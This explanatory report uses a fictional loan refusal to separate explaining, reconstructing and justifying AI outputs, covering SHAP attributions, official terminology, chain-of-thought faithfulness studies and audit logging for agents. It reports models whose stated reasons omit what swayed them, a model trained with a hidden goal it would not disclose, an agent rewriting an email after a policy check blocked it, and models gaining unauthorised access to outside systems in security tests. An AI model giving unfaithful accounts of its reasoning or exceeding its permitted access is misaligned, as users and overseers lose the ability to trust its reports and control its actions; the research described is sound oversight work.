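# Explaining, Reconstructing and Justifying an AI System's Output

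## Three questions about one output

To explain an AI system's output is to say why the system produced it. To reconstruct it is to establish from records what happened when the system ran. Justification concerns whether the people who acted on the output were right to rely on it. Work on the three has developed largely in separate fields. Explainable AI is a branch of computer science, and Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, trace its abbreviation, XAI, to a 2016 research call from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Logs and audit trails come from accounting and computer security, while mostly philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have studied the question of reliance. In ordinary talk, people easily confuse the three and mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. A fictional loan application helps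 to distinguish them.

### Ms A's loan

Ms A applies for a loan. The lender's model gives her application a default risk of 0.8, meaning an estimated 80 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The lender's policy is to refuse anyone who scores above 0.45. A loan officer sees the score and refuses the loan. But the model's input listed two recent defaults that belong to someone else with the same name. With the correct input, her score would have been 0.4, and she would have got the loan under the same policy.

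A model here is a mathematical function whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to past cases, in this example the lender's earlier borrowers and whether they repaid. It takes a list of facts and outputs a number. It uses only that list, so nothing inside the model could have revealed that the defaults were someone else's. The model did not itself refuse the loan. Tajouri and colleagues point out that most so-called decision tools only produce a recommendation, which a person can use or ignore.

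To explain the score of 0.8, we have to identify what in the input and the model produced it rather than a lower score. In Ms A's case, it was the two defaults. If they are removed and everything else stays the same, the score drops to 0.4. Attribution methods, which divide a score among the inputs, are one way to look for such explanations when nobody knows where to start. If the lender had instead blamed her income, she might well have believed it, but the explanation would have been false if income made no difference to the score. "Two recent defaults" is a true explanation of the score even though Ms A has never defaulted on anything, because the defaults were in the model's input.

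Developers ask this question to find faults in a model, and applicants ask it to find out what they can change. Tajouri and colleagues separate the two audiences in their own credit example. The developer gets the contribution of each input and figures on the model's performance, while the applicant learns that another 100 euros of monthly income would secure the loan. Such advice would do little for Ms A, because she already follows the obvious recommendation to have no recent defaults.

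One question is what happened, and in what order. The answer is a sequence of events with evidence for each: which application came in, which credit file the lender's software attached to it, which version of the model ran, what score it produced, when the officer opened the case and when the refusal was sent. The evidence is usually a log, a file to which software adds a timestamped line whenever a given kind of event occurs. The order of the lines matters. If the officer entered the refusal at 10:02 and the score arrived at 10:05, the score played no part in the refusal, and even a perfect explanation of the 0.8 would not explain why Ms A has no loan. Investigators for the lender, a regulator or an insurer ask this question. It is also the most likely of the three to uncover the namesake, because an explanation of the score traces it back no further than the two defaults, and only a record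 can show where those came from.

Was the officer right to rely on the score? The refusal was a mistake, since Ms A qualified under the lender's own rule, but the officer has to be judged on the information available at the time. If the credit file on the screen showed a date of birth that did not match the application form, the officer had a good reason to doubt the score and ignored it. If the file showed only a name, and the lender's matching of files to applicants had worked for years, the officer may have done nothing wrong, and the fault lies with whoever decided to match people by name. An answer therefore needs a standard of conduct as well as the facts, and the exact test for appropriate reliance takes some work to define. Courts and ombudsmen ask the question this way. Applicants often ask it together with why the decision was made. In the French university admissions that Tajouri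 and colleagues examine, most rejected candidates wanted both an explanation and a justification of the decision.

### Four variants of the case

A good answer to one question does not necessarily provide good answers to the others, as small changes to the case show.

| Variant | Does anyone know why? | Can anyone establish what happened? | Was it right to rely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained but not recorded: the lender's letter to Ms A correctly names the two defaults as the cause of the 0.8, but the lender kept no log | Yes | No | Open |
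| Replayable but not understood: the lender stored the input and the model version, and every rerun gives 0.8, but nobody can say which of several hundred entries matters | No | Yes | Open |
| Explained and recorded, yet wrongly relied on: the screen names the defaults, the log is complete, the date of birth in the credit file is plainly not Ms A's, and the officer refuses anyway | Yes | Yes | No |
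| Neither explained nor recorded, yet rightly relied on: the software attaches the correct file and the score is 0.4; before granting the loan the officer checks the official register of defaults and works through the lender's old paper scorecard, which also puts Ms A below the cut-off | No | No | Yes |

Rerunning the model on the recorded input only produces the same score, 0.8. A lender who can rerun the model can also explain the score by deleting entries from the input one at a time until the score changes, which is a good reason to keep the ability to rerun the model. But deleting entries is a separate experiment that someone has to think of and carry out.

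In the case of the checked loan, the officer acted on the model's 0.4, and the check made this reasonable. People treat a colleague's arithmetic the same way when they cannot follow the working but can test the total. The objection that the officer relied only on the register and the scorecard, and not on the model at all, still has some merit.

The variants show that neither an explanation nor a record guarantees the other, and that having both does not make reliance on the output right. Reliance can also be right with neither. The three questions are logically independent, but in practice answering one can still help a good deal with another. If an officer reads that two defaults drove the score, for example, those defaults are an obvious thing to check.

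The three questions also apply to outputs that are not numbers, such as the actions of an AI agent. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses a step, carries it out through software tools such as a search engine or a mail program, takes in the result and chooses again. If a lender gave the officer's work to an agent, it would fetch the credit file, run the scoring model and send the refusal, and each of those actions would be a separate output. "The system" would then be harder to define. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) lists what an agent's behaviour depends on: the source code, the model version, the instructions, the tool definitions, the set-up for retrieving documents, the runtime settings and the environment. Most of these can change while the code stays the same. With no officer involved, the question about reliance would pass to whoever let the agent refuse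 loans unsupervised.

### How official texts use the words

The main official documents on AI distinguish these questions in different ways, and some barely distinguish them. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, set seven requirements. One of these, transparency, covers mechanisms for tracing what a system did, explanations suited to their audience, and telling people they are dealing with a machine.

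The text under that heading links the notions even more closely. PANELFIT's *Ethical and legal issues*, a guide for researchers that restates the requirement, describes traceability as documentation of the data, processes and decisions, and says it should reveal "the reasons why an AI-decision was erroneous". Technical explainability, it says, requires decisions that people can both understand and trace. For Ms A, tracing would provide the reason, because the error was in the input and good documentation would expose it. If the fault were inside the model, the documentation might be flawless and still not contain the reason.

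The guidelines also let reconstruction substitute for explanation. AI4Media's *Ethics and Trustworthy AI Initiatives* summarises their principle of "explicability" as calling for other measures, including traceability and auditability, when a system is too opaque to explain. This is a sensible fallback, but it means that a person who asked why the system produced an output may receive an account of what happened, also labelled "explicability".

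The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates its terms more cleanly. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, matches three terms to questions: transparency to "what happened" in the system, explainability to "how" it made a decision, and interpretability to "why" it made that decision and what the output means to the user. The scheme only partly fits Ms A's case. The "how" and "why" questions both concern the 0.8, and a single account of the two defaults would answer much of both. NIST defines transparency as the extent to which people dealing with a system can get information about it, which includes far more than a record of one run. None of the three terms covers whether the officer was right, though NIST does warn that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair.

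NIST's usage has also changed. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) called a system transparent when its output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainable when people could easily understand its operations, and interpretable when they could use the output to make a meaningful decision. That last sense is much closer to relying on an output than to explaining "why" the system produced it. The 2023 wording may change too, since NIST is revising the framework.

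"Traceability" has the widest range of meanings. Azarang quotes ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, an international standard for the software life cycle, which defines it as the degree to which "logical entities" such as requirements, system elements or tasks can be linked, especially when one comes before another. A lender could meet that definition by linking every part of its scoring software to the requirement behind it, and still have no record of the day it scored Ms A. Azarang also cites a technical report that defines traceability as the degree to which each element of a product "establishes its reason for existing", which is close to justification.

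The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence*, a joint glossary, gives two more versions. The European version is the ability to follow a data input through sampling, labelling, processing and decision making. The American version is the ability to trace the history, application or location of an entity through recorded identification. The glossary adopts the European wording, which fits Ms A's case because her trouble began with one entry in a file.

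The same glossary is less helpful on opacity. Its European source distinguishes how a system functions as a whole, how programmers turned the algorithm into code, and how the program ran in a particular case, including the hardware and the input data. The third is about as close as any of these texts comes to reconstruction. The definition the two sides agreed on drops the distinction and calls a system opaque when its workings are "unavailable or incomprehensible". These problems can occur separately. Ms A's lender might understand its model but have no log of what happened in her case, or it might have complete records from a model that nobody understands.

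Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues met the same difficulty in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, finding no widely accepted definition of transparency across seven standards, guidelines and laws, including the EU's AI Act. Documents used "explainability" and "traceability" interchangeably so often that the researchers counted a definition of either as a definition of transparency, provided the document used the word in a closely related sense. Tajouri and colleagues report that neither the AI Act nor the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, defines an explanation. Because the terms are used so loosely, a lender could present its logs as proof of transparency while Ms A, who wanted to know why, learned nothing, and both could cite official documents to support their positions.

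Azarang comes closest to a clean separation. Provenance is about where a thing came from, traceability is about how things relate, and justifiability is about whether the evidence available at the time warranted a step. Azarang observes that only the question of justifiability can be answered "no". But the step Azarang discusses is the release of an AI system from testing into use, while Ms A's complaint concerns one person acting on one score.

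### Terms

The table below defines the words as this report uses them. These definitions are narrower than most of the official ones, and the right-hand column applies each one to the loan.

| Term | Meaning | In Ms A's case |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Anything an AI system produces that someone may act on, including an agent's action | The score of 0.8 |
| Explanation | An account of why the system produced this output and not another | "Two recent defaults raised the score from 0.4 to 0.8" |
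| Faithful explanation | One that names what in fact caused the output; a plausible explanation only sounds right to its reader | The defaults are faithful; low income might be merely plausible |
| Reconstruction | Establishing from records what happened: inputs, versions, steps, approvals and their order | Finding that the score came before the refusal, and which file fed it |
| Traceability | The property of a system and its records that makes reconstruction possible | The software notes which credit file it attached |
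| Audit trail | A time-ordered record of events that someone keeps so that others can check them later | The lender's log, if a regulator can read it |
| Replay | Running the same system again on the recorded inputs and settings | Getting 0.8 a second time |
| Integrity of a record | Nobody has altered the entries since they were written | No one edited the log after Ms A complained |
| Completeness of a record | Every event that should be in the record is in it | The log includes the officer's opening of the file |
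| Justification | Reasons that show a decision, or reliance on an output, to be acceptable by some standard | Reasons why an officer may act on a score above 0.45 |
| Appropriate reliance | Acting on an output when the information available at the time made that the right choice | Granting the loan on a checked 0.4 |
| Over-reliance | Following an output one should have rejected | Refusing on the 0.8 despite the wrong date of birth |
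| Under-reliance | Rejecting an output one should have followed | Refusing on a hunch after a checked 0.4 |
| Merits | Whether the decision itself was right, however well or badly anyone explained or recorded it | Ms A qualified, so the refusal was wrong |
| Defeater | Information that removes or weakens a reason for relying on an output | The date of birth that is not hers |

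## Explaining an output

The claim that two recent defaults explain Ms A's score is causal, and it is true because the model gives a lower score without them. This test can mislead when causes overlap. If a bankruptcy alone would also have produced her score of 0.8, deleting the defaults would not change the score, and an investigator would have to delete both the defaults and the bankruptcy to find the effect of either.

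Most explanations also contain a comparison, which people often leave unstated. Ms A probably wants to know why the lender refused her rather than approving her, and the answer is whatever would have brought her score down to 0.45. A developer might ask instead why she got 0.8 and not 0.9. The answer to that is her stable job, which doesn't help explain the refusal.

Tajouri and colleagues call answers to "why P rather than Q" contrastive explanations. In their example, a lender tells a refused applicant that her income was 1,000 while approved applicants earned more than 1,500. Comparing her with other people is risky because the comparison could be true even if the model ignored income. The income difference explains the refusal only if removing it would change the result.

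Explaining the model is also different from explaining the world. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". A model can predict well from proxies. If a credit model used postcodes, a postcode might correctly explain somebody's score without ever having caused anybody to miss a payment.

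Four kinds of explanation are common. An attribution assigns each input a share of the output, and a counterfactual describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Some models can write an account of their own reasoning. Researchers can also try to trace the computation inside the model.

### Dividing up Ms A's score

SHAP, a popular attribution method, is based on a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley worked out in the 1950s for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. SHAP uses it to divide an applicant's score among the facts about the applicant.

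Suppose the lender's model uses three facts about Ms A: a low income, two recent defaults and a stable job. The rule requires the model's score for every combination of these facts.

| Facts present | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither low income nor defaults | 0.4 |
| Low income only | 0.5 |
| Defaults only | 0.6 |
| Low income and defaults | 0.9 |

A stable job subtracts 0.1 from any of these scores, so Ms A, with all three facts, gets 0.8.

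A model like this needs a value in every field, so somebody has to decide how to represent an absent fact. For simplicity, the example replaces each absent fact with a reference value, here an ordinary income, no defaults and no stable job. In practice, SHAP usually starts from an average. Tajouri and colleagues define this base value as the expected output across the whole dataset, which includes people with all sorts of credit histories.

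The contribution of a fact i is then

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of facts, S is a set of facts that does not include i, |S| is the size of S, and v(S) is the score when only the facts in S are present. The sum runs over every such set. The second bracket is what i adds to the score when the facts in S are already present. The factorials in the first bracket weight each term so that the sum averages i's contribution over all the orders in which the facts could be added one at a time.

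Low income raises the score by 0.1 (from 0.4 to 0.5) if it comes before the defaults, and by 0.3 (from 0.6 to 0.9) if it comes after them. Each happens in half of the possible orders, and the job changes neither increase, so income gets the average, 0.2. The defaults add 0.2 if they come before income and 0.4 if they come after it, so they get 0.3. The job gets −0.1 in every order. The total is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8, which matches the score with all three included.

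An attribution is not a counterfactual, so Ms A can't rely on it as advice. The defaults contributed 0.3 to her score, and subtracting that leaves 0.5, which the lender would still refuse. But without the defaults the model gives 0.5 for low income minus 0.1 for the job, which makes 0.4, and she gets the loan. The defaults raise her score more in combination with a low income than they do alone, and 0.3 is the average of the two effects.

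The attribution does not contain enough information to work out the counterfactual. A second model might always add 0.2 for low income, add 0.3 for defaults and subtract 0.1 for a stable job. It would give Ms A the same 0.8 and the same three contributions, but deleting her defaults would lower the result to 0.5, and she would still not get a loan. Nobody could tell from her SHAP values which of the two models produced them. Subtracting a contribution gives the right counterfactual in the second model because the facts do not interact. This is one attraction of simple additive formulas, which lenders can use from the start instead of explaining a complicated model afterwards.

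### Several true explanations

A counterfactual avoids the problem because it reports the result of rerunning the system with a changed input. For example, with no defaults, the score would have been 0.4 and the lender would have approved the loan. But many different changes would usually have reversed the decision, and somebody has to choose which to mention.

An ordinary income alone would not have got Ms A approved, since it leaves her score at 0.5. The statement "With an ordinary income and no defaults, you would have been approved" is true, because that combination scores 0.3, but it might send her looking for a better-paid job that she does not need. Tajouri and colleagues give a counterfactual of the same form, with a minimum income and no defaults in the past year, and a reader cannot tell from it whether one change alone would have been enough. Martens and colleagues describe a worse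 case, in which a lender tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan, but does not tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

Attribution methods can disagree for a similar reason. Adding the defaults to the reference applicant's file raises the score by 0.2, removing them from Ms A's file lowers it by 0.4, and their Shapley value is 0.3. All three figures correctly describe the same model. Martens and colleagues note that researchers define a feature's importance in several ways, including how steeply the prediction changes with it, its approximate Shapley value, and its weight in a simpler model. A method called LIME uses the last definition. It makes small changes to an applicant's data, collects the original model's scores, and fits a simpler model to them. The explanation describes the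 simpler model, so it is only as good as that model's match to the original for similar applicants. When two methods rank income and defaults differently, one of them may be wrong, or they may be measuring different things. Rerunning the model on changed inputs is the best way to find out.

Instability is a different fault, in which the same method gives different answers about the same model and applicant. Three facts have eight combinations, but thirty have more than a billion, so the software tries a random sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two SHAP runs with different random seeds can produce different lists of important features. A larger sample should reduce this problem, but it would not reduce disagreement between methods that define importance differently.

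An explanation can also be false. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a lender cites an applicant's employment stability, which the model does not use. The error is hard to spot from the outside because lenders generally do care about employment, so the applicant would find the explanation plausible. The problem is much bigger with systems that write their own explanations.

### The model's own account

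Ms A's scoring model produces only a number. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text, so if the lender asked one to assess the application, it could also ask for reasons. Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. They can also explain an answer afterwards. Both kinds of explanation are generated text. A model that has learned from human writing will tend to give the reasons a person would give for refusing a loan, whether or not those reasons contributed to the refusal.

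*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which the written steps correspond to the reasoning mechanisms that the model actually used. Since these mechanisms are hard to read directly, most researchers change something and watch the output. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, written reasoning can be unfaithful in three ways, and no single test catches them all:

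- The model may have settled on an answer already and then produced a justification for it. Researchers test for this by planting a cue that changes the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra computation that goes with writing more text, although the words do not reflect that computation. Researchers cut or corrupt the steps and see whether performance drops as it should.
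- The text may carry hidden information in its exact wording. Researchers paraphrase it, and if performance drops, the wording was doing some work that a reader could not see.

Most of the published numbers come from experiments that plant a cue in the prompt, so that the experimenter knows one cause of the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

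*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, extended this work by adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that had influenced its answer 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so length is not a sign of faithfulness. When further training by trial and reward taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

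Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each of six hints that pointed to a particular wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor, and another said that the model had picked that answer in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and Young counted the hint as the cause each time. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent.

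These results are hard to compare with Anthropic's, though they look far better. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies and scored 74.8 per cent in Young's, almost double its earlier figure. Young attributes this to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The scores also depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which combined keyword searches with a panel of three other models, gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B it gave 98.9 per cent, where Claude Sonnet 4 had given 68.3. The type of hint mattered too: the models acknowledged the supposed earlier answer in 35.5 per cent of cases and a stolen answer key in 79.4 per cent. A faithfulness percentage therefore means very little unless the hint and the judge are reported with it.

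### What users see

A user often sees only the final answer. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

The newest measurements of current models concern these final answers. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven leading models 1,708 trivia and common-misconception questions, adding a suggestion from the user such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. The researchers then asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had answered X with it but gave X at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if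 the model gave X in at least three reruns, or had not answered X in the first place.

This test is stricter than most because it also penalises a model for crediting a suggestion that made no difference. The results for six of the models show why this penalty is needed.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |
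| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% |

GPT-5 mini scores highest in the first column, but it credits the user almost as often when the suggestion made no difference, so its statements give hardly any information about whether the suggestion mattered. Zhou and colleagues combine the two columns into a balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that guesses would score 0.50, and the eleven models scored between 0.50 and 0.66.

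The suggestions rarely worked. Wrong suggestions swayed the leading models in 0.6 to 5.9 per cent of cases on trivia and 3.1 to 11.8 per cent on misconceptions, so the figure of 10 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 rests on 126 cases. A model that usually ignores bad suggestions but does not mention the few it follows may still be a better adviser than one that follows many and mentions them all, though someone who receives an affected answer has no way of knowing that it was affected.

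Better statements seem to depend at least partly on training. Zhou and colleagues trained four small open models on their own answers, correcting only the final line to match what the reruns had shown. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. When they instead trained a model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, it scored 0.74 in the reasoning but still only 0.50 in the final answer. The improved models were still wrong in about one case in six across several types of information. The researchers also do not claim that the models had learned to observe themselves, since a model could learn to predict from the question and the suggestion alone when it is likely to be swayed.

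### Reasons that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions with no added hints, so the problem is not limited to artificial tests with planted hints. One sign of unfaithful reasoning is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

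The way information is presented can also affect a model's output without the model reporting it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026), four models made decisions such as whether to halt a deployment. Changing the framing of a report reversed between half and four-fifths of the selected decisions, and the models acknowledged the framing in only 20 to 68 per cent of cases.

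Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, examined the kind of explanation Ms A would want, which is why a model chose one option and not another. A model chose among several films or people with short profiles, then named something missing from a rejected candidate's profile, such as the date of a director's death. About 32 per cent of these claims were false because the profile did contain the fact. When a claim was accurate, Rastogi added a sentence with the missing fact and asked again. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had rejected a 1921 film because its profile lacked the director's date of death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added the date, but not when Rastogi added an irrelevant sentence of similar length.

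Most of the results were less clear. Across three small models choosing among four options, the missing fact moved the choice more than the irrelevant sentence did, with an odds ratio of 3.57. Rastogi could not confirm this with three other models, or when the original three had six options. The best-supported finding was that the irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was added to the candidate the model had named than when it was added to one the model had not mentioned. The explanations seem to have identified the close rival better than the reason it lost.

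### The case for self-explanations

Tests that look for failures can make self-explanations seem worse than they are. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue that these tests also become less informative as models improve, because fewer tricks work on better models. They propose instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with similar inputs.

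To measure this, they had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements about heart disease, income, employees likely to quit and other subjects. A second model, the predictor, saw one case and the first model's answer. It then guessed the first model's answer to a case that differed in one or two respects, once without the first model's explanation of its original answer and once with it. The researchers divided the improvement in the predictor's accuracy by the largest improvement possible. If explanations raise accuracy from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 points, or 30 per cent.

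The gain was positive for every model and ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some access to information about themselves that outsiders lack. This is a significant point in favour of asking a model for its reasons instead of relying only on outside analysis.

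Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations, however, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation was false, but it was specific enough for the researchers to disprove it with a rerun and discover that the victims' sex had made the difference.

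*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own decision would change. If the decision changes, the model has found something the decision depends on. Larger models did this better. One style of prompt produced smaller edits that agreed more closely with what humans considered important, but these edits changed the decision less often. The explanations were more plausible but less faithful, so a reviewer who judged them by plausibility would have picked the wrong prompt.

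### Looking inside the model

All of these experiments infer the cause of an output from how the output changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports an objection by Parcalabescu and Frank that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works internally. Even for a simple sum, a model can give consistent outputs that don't reflect its internal workings.

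Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for the connections between them. They found two parallel paths, one that estimates the total and one that works out its last digit exactly, which combine to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1.

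The school method predicts the model's answers, since both methods give the right total, but it is a false account of how the model computes them. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Other models seem to add in other ways, so an account of one model's arithmetic can't be assumed to apply to another's. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a kind of spiral, and proposed that they add by manipulating these spirals, much as one might turn the hands of a clock.

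Researchers can check an internal account using the same logic as deleting Ms A's defaults, but they change something inside the model. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude first activates features for Texas and then arrives at Austin. When Anthropic researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. This is good evidence that activating the Texas features was a cause of the original answer.

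Such methods can also catch invented reasoning. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps were faithful, and the researchers found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. When it had to give the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and wrote intermediate steps that would lead to that answer. It would have been hard to tell these cases apart from the text alone.

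Explanations based on a model's internals have revealed things that developers did not know or could not learn by asking the model. Anthropic's researchers had expected to show that Claude does not plan ahead when it writes rhyming verse, but found that it selects possible rhymes before starting the line. In another experiment, they studied a model that their colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model tended not to disclose the goal when asked, but the researchers found features related to it. They also traced one source of invented facts. Claude declines to answer by default, and a feature that signals a familiar name switches this default off. When that feature activates by mistake for a name that Claude has seen but has no information about, Claude makes something up.

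These methods are laborious, though. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that the methods captured only a fraction of the computation even for short prompts, and that some of what they showed might be an artefact of the tools. It also said that understanding the result took a few hours for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a loan file is far longer. For most outputs today, an internal account is more useful for checking explanations that take less work to produce than for replacing them.

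### When stated reasoning can be trusted

The square root and cosine examples suggest that stated reasoning tracks the computation when the model can carry out the written steps and uses them to reach the answer. If a model could answer just as well without writing anything, the text may play no part in the result. Even a model that needs to write may not be using the steps it writes. In the second failure that Davies and Bearman describe, the model benefits from the additional computation, and the content of the text doesn't matter. The practical test is to alter a step and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

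It is less clear whether bigger models are more faithful. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more. Young found no strong relationship between a model's size and whether it acknowledges hints. In tests by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved with size in one family of open models but showed no clear trend among commercial ones. These findings are compatible, since a model could follow its written steps closely and still not mention the hint that led to them.

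Success on one test also carries over only partly to others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares two types of test, which check whether a model's answer changes after its written reasoning is altered or after it is made to unlearn the knowledge behind a step. Models trained to do well on one type improved only unevenly on the other. It is therefore unwise to accept a single score as proof of faithfulness. Yet Davies and Bearman reviewed the disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to October 2026 and found that none of them reports a set of tests covering all three failures.

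The evidence on whether models' reasoning is becoming more faithful is mixed. In Anthropic's own evaluations, unfaithful reasoning persists but is becoming less common in more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggested that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, and that it was substantially better able to control what appears in its chain of thought. As Davies and Bearman say, that ability does not make a model's reasoning unfaithful, but a model would probably need it to disguise its reasoning deliberately.

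### Whose defaults?

Suppose the lender had none of these problems and had calculated the contributions exactly, confirmed by a rerun that Ms A would have scored 0.4 without the defaults, and traced the entry through every step of the model to the final 0.8. Its explanation would be as faithful to the model as possible, even though the two defaults in it belong to somebody else.

No improvement in explanation methods would help here, because Ms A's input said only "recent defaults: 2", with no indication of whose they were.

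## Reconstructing an output

An investigator has to check the lender's records to find out whose defaults they were. Suppose the records show that the lender's software requested Ms A's file from a credit agency by name alone, that the agency sent the file of another person with that name, and that the software copied "2" from that file into the model's input. The investigator could establish all of this without knowing anything about how the model works.

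How much an investigator can reconstruct depends on what people kept. Reconstruction has four levels. The first is provenance, which is information about where things came from, such as the agency that supplied the credit file and the data on which the lender trained its model. The second is an event record, which lists what the system and the people around it did, and when. The third is an exact replay, and the fourth is a replay with one thing changed, such as an input with the two defaults removed.

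Each level can reveal something the others miss. Provenance reveals the namesake. The event record shows that the officer had the score before refusing the loan. A replay shows that the stored model and input give 0.8, so the screen was not showing another applicant's score. A replay without the defaults shows that they caused the score. Only the event record covers the loan officer's decision, because the officer now knows how the case turned out and cannot repeat the decision under the original conditions.

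An event record also needs enough detail to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a log that notes an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back, so nobody can reconstruct the call. In another example, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log leaves out that a policy check had blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent rewrote it, and that a person approved the second attempt. Without those steps, an auditor can't tell whether the agent followed the policy or found a way round it.

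Someone also has to search the record. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some of the relevant transcripts. Staff found them in August while preparing files for METR, an outside evaluator, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

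### Which system acted

A replay is only as reliable as the match between the current system and the one that produced the output. For Ms A's scoring model, ensuring that match might require keeping just one file, but an agent has many more parts to keep. The table applies Azarang's list of these parts to an agent that handles loan applications.

| Part | In a lending agent | A change that could alter its behaviour |
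|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program that passes the model's choices to the tools | A programmer fixes a bug |
| Model version | The language model that chooses each step | The provider updates the model but keeps its name |
| Instructions | The text that sets out the lending policy | A manager lowers the cut-off from 0.45 to 0.40 |
| Retrieval settings | The documents the agent can search, and how | Someone adds an old policy to the collection |
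| Tool definitions | The descriptions of the credit-file search and the mail program | The search starts to require a date of birth |
| Runtime configuration | Settings such as how random the model's choice of words is | An engineer turns the randomness up |
| Environment | The hardware, the network and the outside data | The credit agency corrects a file |

The environment is easy to get wrong. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet. An investigator who reran the test from the instructions alone would have rebuilt the intended environment, without internet access, where the incident could not have happened.

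There are two ways to record which version of a part was in use. A nominal reference is a label that people maintain by convention, such as "lending-agent v12". A content-addressed reference is a digest, a short string of characters that software computes from the part itself. If someone changes one word of the instructions and forgets to update the label, the label stays at v12 but the digest changes. Azarang describes an organisation whose digests were all correct although its release name had been wrong for twelve consecutive releases.

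A platform can make labels more dependable by preventing edits to saved versions. But a saved version may only contain pointers. Azarang found that Google's Vertex AI keeps unchangeable revisions of an agent, but some fields in them hold the storage addresses of files that can still change. On Vercel, another platform, a team can redirect requests to a different model without creating a new deployment.

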